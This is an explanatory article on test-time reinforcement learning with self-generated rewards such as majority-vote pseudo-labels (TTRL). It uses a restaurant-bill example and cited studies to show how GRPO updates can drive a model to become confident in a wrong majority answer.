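# Test-time reinforcement learning on self-generated rewards, and how it becomes confident in wrong answers

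## Training a model while it answers

Test-time reinforcement learning is a family of methods that keep training a language model on the questions it has to answer, before it gives its final answers. Ordinarily, a developer trains a model, then freezes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) before putting it to use. Researchers first departed from this practice in computer vision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sun and colleagues, whose image classifier adjusted its weights on each unlabelled test picture before classifying it. It did this by practising a side task, guessing the picture's rotation from four options. This is called test-time training. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to language models that solve mathematics and science problems, using reinforcement learning, which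 is training by reward, to change the weights.

Test-time reinforcement learning on self-generated rewards is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. But a reward that comes from the model's own output can make the model more certain of a wrong answer.

### The model as a policy

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the draws are random, asking the same model a question eight times usually produces eight different responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that picks actions with certain probabilities. Here the policy is the model with its current weights, and an action is a whole response. Each sampled response is called a rollout.

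*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a question about how much a family spends at a restaurant if it orders one appetizer at $10 and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. The food costs $90, and the tip brings the bill to $108. One sampled response in the paper leaves out the appetizer, adds a $16 tip to $80 and arrives at $96. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for this question. Five end on $108, two end on $96, and one leaves out the tip and ends on $90.

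### One training step

A reward is a number that scores a rollout. With an answer key to hand the scoring is easy: 1 for each rollout that ends on 108, 0 for the other three. A policy-gradient update then changes the weights so that rollouts scoring above their group's average become more probable and rollouts scoring below it become less probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

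Here θ is the weights, x is the question, and y₁ to y_G are the G rollouts in the group. R_i is the reward of rollout i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and η is a small step size. The term π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives rollout y_i in reply to x, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. The bracket determines how far to move the weights, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

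For the restaurant bill the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The update weights each rollout by its advantage, which is its reward minus this average. The advantage is +0.375 for each of the five rollouts that ended on 108 and −0.625 for each of the other three. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only makes the estimate less noisy, so subtracting the average does not add a penalty for the lower-reward rollouts.

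Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), builds on this comparison within a group. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate what an average response would score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their mean reward. It then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the example's +0.375 and −0.625 into about +0.77 and −1.29. In the version that scores only final answers, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a rollout that reaches 108 through two mistakes that cancel out gets as much credit as a sound one. Two further terms limit each update. One clips how much the update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and the other penalises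 the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

The size of a GRPO update depends on how much the rewards within a group of rollouts differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update equals the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, that standard deviation is 0.48 when five rollouts earn the reward, 0.33 when seven do, and zero when all or none do, so a unanimous group produces no reward-driven change. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

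GRPO cannot check whether its rewards are correct. If the two rollouts that ended on 96 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the same formula gives those two wrong rollouts +0.75 each and the others −0.25 each. The model then becomes more likely to leave out the appetizer.

### Three ways to spend more computation on a question

The simplest way to use several rollouts per question is to take a vote, without changing the weights. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many responses to each question and returned the most common final answer. In the restaurant bill example, 108 wins with five votes, against two and one for the other answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure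 is for a single response generated by always choosing the most probable next token. They attributed the gain to correct lines of reasoning agreeing on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

Voting can only bring out ability the model already has. For UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to the rollout, and got 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count. PaLM gave its rollouts about equal probabilities, so the weights did little to separate good solutions from bad ones. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also requires answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Voting leaves the model unchanged, so if 96 wins, the only result is one wrong answer.

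Huang and colleagues also used the votes for training. They sampled 32 rollouts for each question in a training set, kept the rollouts that ended on the most common answer, and fine-tuned PaLM-540B for 10,000 steps to reproduce them. On separate GSM8K test questions, accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The most common answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. Huang and colleagues note that it is "not necessarily a correct answer". For the restaurant bill, the five rollouts ending on 108 would enter the training data, but if 96 had won the vote, the rollouts ending on 96 would have entered instead.

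Huang and colleagues had reason to think such errors would do little harm. On the GSM8K training questions, the most common answer was right more often when it had a large vote share (the fraction of rollouts that gave it). Wrong answers that won the vote tended to have fewer rollouts behind them, so they contributed fewer training examples. All the votes also came from the original model, before fine-tuning began, so training could not change the labels.

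Test-time training with reinforcement learning removes that separation. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the loop for majority votes. The loop samples several answers to each question from the current model, takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, rewards the rollouts that match it, updates the weights, and samples again from the changed model. The labels therefore change as the model changes. On the restaurant bill, a first vote of five out of eight for 108 might become six or seven out of eight after some updates, and training on other questions may overturn a vote that the original model would have got wrong. The loop can also reinforce a wrong answer. If 96 leads the first count, the next count comes from a model that leans further towards 96.

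An adaptation run is one stretch of this training on a given set of questions, from the first update to the final answers. The set may be a whole benchmark or a single problem. The training uses the test questions but not their answers, so it does not leak the answers to the model. It does take a lot of computation. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report runs on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, in which the model went through the questions 80 times and produced 64 rollouts per question on each pass. That is 5,120 rollouts per question, compared with the 40 that Wang and colleagues used for voting.

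When the run ends, the operator can keep the new weights, which Niu and colleagues call the continual policy, or restore the original ones, which they call the episodic policy. (Zuo and colleagues use "episode" to mean a single pass through the questions.) Restoring the original weights limits any damage to the questions in that run, but it also discards whatever the model gained. Keeping the new weights lets later questions benefit, but any mistake the run has trained in also remains, and later runs can add to it. Niu and colleagues advise against persistent, large-scale changes to a model when the feedback is poor or the changes can't be rolled back.

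### Rewards without an answer key

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the developer picks problems whose answers are known, or programming tasks that come with tests. At test time that supply runs out. Someone puts a question to a model because they do not have the answer, and a person who could mark all eight rollouts on the restaurant bill would have no need of the model. Zuo and colleagues give the difficulty as a question: "How to obtain rewards for RL at test-time?" Some tasks escape it, since a computer can run a program and see whether it works. For the rest, researchers have tried four substitutes that the model can produce by itself:

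- **Agreement:** a rollout earns 1 if its answer is the most common in its group and 0 otherwise, which is the rule behind Zuo and colleagues' Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL).
- **Confidence:** the training favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability, or pushes the model to concentrate its probability on fewer alternatives.
- **Self-grading:** the model receives its own answer back with a request to evaluate it, and software turns the verdict into a reward, as in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023).
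- **Self-play:** the model writes practice problems related to the one it faces and earns rewards for solving them, often with agreement among its own solutions standing in for an answer key.

Each of these is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for correctness. For agreement, at least, Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gathered decent evidence of a link with correctness, but they did so using models that had not yet been trained to agree with themselves. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people start optimising for it. An update that rewards agreement can succeed by making the model right more often, or simply by making its rollouts more alike. Eight rollouts that all end on 96 earn the same reward as eight that all end on 108.

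## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

Zuo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab released Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) in April 2025. TTRL runs the majority-vote loop and updates the model with GRPO.

### The algorithm

For each question, the current model produces 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common as the pseudo-label. If aᵢ is the final answer of response i, and â is the pseudo-label, then

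$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{64}\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad R_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All 64 responses vote, but the GRPO update uses only 32 of them, which saves computation. The whole loop, in simplified form:

```
repeat for the chosen number of passes:
    for each question in the benchmark:
        responses = 64 samples from the current model
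        answers   = the final answer of each response
        label     = the most common answer
        rewards   = 1 for each answer equal to label, else 0
        batch     = 32 of the responses, with their rewards
        update the model's weights on batch with GRPO
```

In the restaurant bill example, suppose 40 responses end on 108, 16 on 96 and 8 on 90. The majority answer, 108, becomes the label, and about 20 of the 32 responses in the batch receive a reward. A wrong label does less harm than one might expect, because wrong responses that disagree with it still correctly receive a reward of 0.

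### Results on four benchmarks

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on each of four benchmarks. Three consist of competition problems: AIME 2024 has 30, AMC has 83, and MATH-500 has 500, graded from level 1 to level 5. The fourth, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model went through MATH-500 10 times, AMC 30 times and AIME 2024 80 times, since smaller and harder sets needed more passes. The scores below are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct, estimated from 16 responses per question.

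| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

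Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is Meta's. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving about four of the 30 problems to about twelve. Zuo and colleagues also repeated that run three times with a preview version of their code, always choosing the most probable next token. The scores were 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7, so the runs differed by at most one problem. The same model's GPQA score fell slightly. It had started only four points above blind guessing, so its votes contained little information.

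TTRL can make a model more accurate than its original majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. This is possible because later labels come from the current model as it trains. After training on AMC, single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's vote over 16 responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its original 64-response vote on every benchmark in that comparison.

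Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers. This leaks the test to the model, so they used the resulting accuracy as an upper limit. TTRL's accuracy stayed close to that limit throughout training. A model adapted to one benchmark also improved on the others, which they take as evidence against overfitting.

### Newer models and a later rerun

These are small models, most of them from 2024. The newest in the table, Qwen3-8B from 2025, gained 19.8 points on AIME 2024 with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Zuo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. Its score rose from 51.7 to 69.2 on AIME 2024, but only from 89.6 to 90.9 on MATH-500, where it had little room to improve.

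Later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reran the method on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks. They used 32 votes per question and trained on eight responses. They scored each model at the end of the run rather than at its peak, because a user without an answer key can't tell when a run has started to go wrong. TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and reduced it in four. In the other three, the run collapsed before the end.

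There is little evidence about larger models. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of work on unreliable rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that the trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Shorter responses and a better fit to the format

All five models in the 2026 rerun were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had already trained them to follow requests in a set format. They gained 4.7 to 17.1 points on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains on that benchmark came from base models, which have only learned to predict text. TTRL raised one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 32.7 to 73.0. In the rerun, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 73.2 before any test-time training. The sampling settings differed, but the similar scores suggest that most of the 40-point gain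 was ability that ordinary instruction tuning also brings out.

Response lengths are further evidence of this. Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On level 1, the easiest, the average response shrank from about 2,340 tokens to about 620, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model did worse on level 1 than on level 3, where it scored 36.3%, so a lack of mathematical ability can't be the main reason for its low score. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and with an average so close to the limit, many were probably cut off. The voting reward discourages this, because a response without a readable final answer can't match the label.

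Some of the gain may also come from less random output. TTRL doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's AIME 2024 score when Zuo and colleagues sampled the model's answers. When they instead took the most probable token at each step, the model scored 20.0 after TTRL, the same as the starting score they quote from another group's paper.

The wording around a question also affects accuracy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's question, substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen base models. In their reinforcement-learning runs on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly recovered the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

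Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with official and standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original under a proper evaluation. This criticism casts doubt on the size of TTRL's gains and weakens the evidence from transfer between benchmarks, since a model that has learned to finish its answers and put them in the right place would improve on every benchmark.

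### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward contributes to accuracy in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems, changed only the reward rule, and measured accuracy on MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
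| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

For the third rule, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong and rewarded responses that gave that answer.

Majority voting gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards. The experiment differs from TTRL because Shao and colleagues fixed the labels before training and did not train on the test questions. Still, it makes TTRL's near match with training on true answers much less impressive, because random rewards also come fairly close on this model and benchmark.

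Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote down the output it predicted. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. After training on any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. When the researchers forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python," Qwen's accuracy before training rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6 points.

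The remaining puzzle is how random rewards can push a model in any direction. A response is as likely to earn a positive advantage as a negative one, so the pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Let r be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let ε be the clipping limit, for example 0.2. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer has any effect, but a negative one still does. Once r falls below 1 − ε, only a positive one does. With random rewards, the average push on the token is therefore

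$$\text{push}=\begin{cases}+\mu & r<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon\le r\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & r>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is a positive number. Wu and colleagues work through the case of a token with an old probability of 0.85. The downward push would begin at 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Such a token can be pushed up on average but never down, so what the model already does with high probability becomes more probable still. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates mostly stay between them. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and individual runs went up or down by chance.

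Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived bounds on the effect of clipping and concluded that it is too weak to teach a model anything. In their account, clipping makes the model more deterministic, which does not improve accuracy by itself. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, which would mean the effect isn't specific to Qwen-Math.

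Other results support Shao and colleagues' view that the effect depends on the model. On the logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two tasks. Chen and colleagues also cite an objection from Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to evaluation artefacts and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

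Results for TTRL itself also conflict. Shao and colleagues ran it on ten models for 100 training steps and found consistent gains on Qwen models but often none on other families, whereas Zuo and colleagues report gains on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. The 2026 rerun partly supports Zuo and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.3 to 57.4 on MATH-500, but the same model's runs on two other benchmarks collapsed.

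### Benchmark questions in the training data

A model can also improve on a benchmark by reproducing answers it saw before release. Wu and colleagues tested for this by cutting off each MATH-500 problem after 60% of its text and asking models to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of word-for-word completion was 42.2% on AMC and 20% on AIME 2024, the other two mathematics benchmarks Zuo and colleagues used. It was zero on the more recent AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

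Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. On the 5-step and 10-step problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when rewards reflected how close its answer was to the true value. Random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards help only by making models recall memorised answers. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new. In particular, long arithmetic may not involve a useful habit, such as writing code, that random rewards could amplify.

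If Qwen had the answers stored, its low score before training needs explaining. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on uninformative rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers were more predictable to the trained version than to the original, while the text as a whole was less predictable, as one would expect from a shortcut to stored answers. Llama did not show this split. Copying activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from the trained model into the original restored correct answers up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Scaling particular neurons in this region could raise or lower performance on the contaminated questions. Yan and colleagues also found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B, so switching to that newer model doesn't remove the problem.

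Yan and colleagues found only small gains on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute these gains to better formatting and to ability the model already had. Memorisation and better formatting can both contribute to gains, and their effects are hard to separate on the older benchmarks.

AIME 2025 is a cleaner test of TTRL because its questions are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4%, or from about two problems to five, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct rose from 8.0% to 15.2%. A third model gained less than a point, and the runs for the other two collapsed. TTRL can therefore produce gains that memorised questions do not explain, but the evidence is weak because the test has only 30 problems.

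### When TTRL fails

Zuo and colleagues trace failures in their early experiments to two sources, one of which is unsuitable training settings, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples tokens, and the number of passes over the data. They recommend a temperature of 1.0 over 0.6 for hard benchmarks, because more varied responses let the model make better use of what it already knows. In failed runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature and batch size, entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities) stayed high throughout, so the model never settled on answers. Small, hard datasets also need more passes.

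The other source of failure is too little prior knowledge. TTRL trains on whatever questions it gets, without filtering out those too hard for the model or starting with easier ones. The evidence is the experiment on MATH-500's difficulty levels, where the gain fell from 45.4 points on level 1 to 16.8 on level 5, though the model still improved. A clearer failure is Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

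Neither condition obviously explains one drop in accuracy in the 2026 rerun. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5%, about four times the rate of random guessing, to 10.9% after TTRL.

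## How a wrong majority becomes a certainty

A model can start well above chance and still lose accuracy under TTRL, because pass@1 averages over questions while the majority vote picks one answer for each question. Suppose that on every question of a four-option test, a model chooses the right option 40% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing, but the wrong option wins the vote on every question. Training on the majority answer would then push its pass@1 towards zero.

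In the restaurant bill problem, the right total is $108, and a model that leaves out the appetizer gets $96. Suppose a model gets $96 in 40% of its rollouts and $108 in 30%. The other 30% are spread over many wrong totals, none of them common.

### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

Wang and colleagues, who reran TTRL on five models in 2026, split the errors of majority voting into two kinds. In population-majority bias, the model's true favourite, meaning the answer that would win with unlimited rollouts, is wrong. In finite-rollout variation, the true favourite loses the vote by chance because the sample is small.

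In the example, the model's most likely answer, 96, is wrong. With 64 rollouts, 96 gets more votes than the correct answer, 108, about 81% of the time. The correct answer gets more votes about 15% of the time, and the rest are ties. When 108 wins, the label is right only because of sampling error. If the model's most likely answer were correct, the same kind of error would make the label wrong.

For questions with only two possible answers, Wang and colleagues put a limit on the sampling error. Let ρ be the chance that a single rollout is right, m the number of votes, and V the chance that the vote misses the model's favourite. Then

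$$V \le e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent draws strays from its true value. When ρ is above one half, the favourite is right, and the label is wrong with probability V. When ρ is below one half, the favourite is wrong, and the label is wrong with probability 1 − V. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the label is therefore wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−0.02m). The formula gives only a minimum, and the exact chance, from the binomial distribution, is higher:

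| Votes | Label is wrong at least | Exact chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 17 | 29% | 80% |
| 65 | 73% | 95% |
| 257 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

More votes therefore make a wrong label more likely. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the last column would instead give the chance that the label is right, so extra votes would help.

As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong labels across a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adding more votes cannot bring it lower. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 votes on AMC, the larger counts gave steadier labels and steadier gains in accuracy, as expected if extra votes remove only sampling error. Their theoretical analysis covers a variant of TTRL that trains on pairs of rollouts, teaching the model to prefer one that matches the majority answer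 over one that doesn't. Their upper bound on the trained model's error includes a separate term for the share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong, and neither more votes nor more training pairs would shrink that term.

With more than two possible answers, the right answer wins if it is more common than each wrong answer, even if it appears in less than half of the rollouts. For example, 108 could win with 10% of the rollouts if no wrong total had more than 9%. Voting can work on hard questions as long as the wrong answers are scattered. It fails when too many of the model's mistakes produce the same wrong answer, as happens when rollouts leave out the appetizer.

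### Why the samples cannot expose a wrong favourite

In a second version of the question, the restaurant gives the appetizer away for free, so the right total is $96. A model that tends to overlook the appetizer might answer both versions with the same mix of totals, 96 in 40% of rollouts and 108 in 30%. Its majority answer is then right only for the second version. Any rule that judges a label only by those answers will either accept 96 for both versions or reject it for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

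Wang and colleagues use vote share to measure how likely a label is to change if the model samples again, and they note that it does not determine whether the label is correct. A wrong answer with 90% of the votes therefore looks more reliable than a correct one with 30%. Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger vote share were right more often, but they needed an answer key to show this. The relationship also holds only on average, so it can't be used to identify which high-vote answers are wrong.

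The votes are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) proves that when rollouts share a hidden common factor, the average majority-vote reward differs from the average reward that the true answers would give. In the restaurant example, the common factor could be a tendency to misread the sentence about the appetizer, and 64 rollouts that misread it the same way would be repeating one mistake.

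Rollouts do contain more than a final answer, and the text leading up to the answer may help to identify mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) stopped each response at several intermediate steps and compared how probable the model found each of the sampled final answers at that point. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the response's own answer was already the most probable at 82% of the steps on average in correct responses, and at 24% in incorrect ones. But Zhang and colleagues needed labelled questions to establish this difference, and the signal still consists of the model's own probabilities. A model that dropped the appetizer in its first line and made no further mistakes could find 96 the most probable answer from the start.

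### How a wrong label can still produce correct rewards

Some rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose a weaker model produces 64 rollouts for the restaurant bill, with 12 ending on 96, 10 on the correct total of 108, and 42 on other totals. The most common answer, 96, becomes the label. The 12 rollouts that ended on 96 wrongly get a reward of 1, and the 10 that ended on 108 wrongly get 0. The other 42 get 0, as they would have with the correct label, so 42 of the 64 rewards (66%) are correct.

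Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit", and it is why label accuracy and reward accuracy need to be distinguished. Label accuracy is how often the pseudo-label is the true answer, and reward accuracy is how often a rollout gets the reward that the true answer would have given it. When they ran TTRL on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy was only 37% at the start, but reward accuracy was 92%. They attribute the difference to how scattered the answers were, as the original model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

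The two figures are connected by simple arithmetic. If the label is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, the rewards are wrong for the rollouts that gave the winning answer (a share w) and for those that gave the true answer (a share c). If L is the label accuracy, then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = L + (1-L)(1-w-c)$$

where w and c are averages over the wrongly labelled questions. Putting in 37% and 92% gives a w + c of about 13%, so the wrong winner and the true answer together received only about one rollout in eight on those questions.

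But reward accuracy makes the training signal look better than it is. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got only 12.9% of its AIME 2024 responses right. A rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%, yet the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example with 64 rollouts, that rule would assign the correct reward to 54 of them, while the majority vote does so for 42.

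The direction of the update matters more than the number of correct rewards. When 12 of the 64 rollouts get a reward of 1, the group's average is about 0.19. The rollouts that ended on 96 get an advantage of +0.81 and all the others get −0.19, so the ten correct rollouts are penalized as much as the 42 scattered ones. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a wrong answer has seven votes and the right one has four. The right answer gets no reward, although it is a close second.

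If training on a wrong label helps, it is probably because the model learns something general about answering questions. The model uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one changes its answers to others. Rewarding 96 also rewards reasoning in steps, finishing the response, and putting a number where the program extracts it. This may be why Shao and colleagues' model became more accurate even when wrong answers were rewarded.

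A small experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Unsupervised RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which nobody supplies the answers. Several of the researchers also worked on TTRL. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time for 100 passes each. The reward favoured confident responses, and the highest-scoring response on these problems was usually wrong. Even so, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Training on errors can therefore help on other problems, but the experiment doesn't show how often. These two problems were probably easy to correct, since they were the only ones of 25 in an earlier experiment that the model got right after training on the problem itself.

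Scattered wrong answers protect reward accuracy, but this protection weakens as one wrong answer spreads. In the formula, w rises towards 1 on the wrongly labelled questions, and reward accuracy falls towards label accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' run shows part of this decline, with reward accuracy starting at 92% and later staying above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

Wrong answers scatter little when a question has few options. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely. On a question with four options, the answer chosen as the label has at least a quarter of the votes. If it is wrong, at least a quarter of the rewards are wrong, plus those of the rollouts that chose the right option. With two options, a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

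This fits the results on GPQA, a set of four-option questions on which all six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison gained the least. But the questions are also harder and outside mathematics, so the number of options can't be the only cause. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, Wang and colleagues found that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.4% to 76.1%, although it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much less accurate. The larger model's most common answer was probably right on far more of the questions, and in that case it matters less how widely the wrong answers are scattered.

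### What an update does to the odds

So far the weights have stayed fixed. To see what training adds, He and colleagues start from a standard objective for reinforcement learning, which is the average reward minus a penalty for changing the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from a reference policy, here the model before the update. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized, so a large β keeps the model close to where it was.

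With a majority-vote reward, the calculation needs only one quantity, the probability that a rollout ends on the majority answer. Call it p₀ before the update and p after it. The average reward is simply p. The best policy leaves the proportions within the rewarded group unchanged, and does the same within the unrewarded group, because altering them would increase the penalty without earning any reward. The objective then becomes

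$$p-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac1\beta
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The odds of the majority answer are p/(1 − p). Each idealised update multiplies these odds by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right.

With β = 2 the multiplier is 1.65. In the restaurant example, 96 starts at 40%, which means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.1, which is a probability of 52%. If 96 keeps winning the vote, five updates give the following:

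| Updates | 96 (wrong) | 108 (right) | All other totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 89% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is also the share of rollouts that get the correct reward, because only those ending on one of the scattered wrong totals are scored correctly. That share falls from 30% to 5%. After ten updates, 99% of rollouts would end on 96 and only one in 200 on 108.

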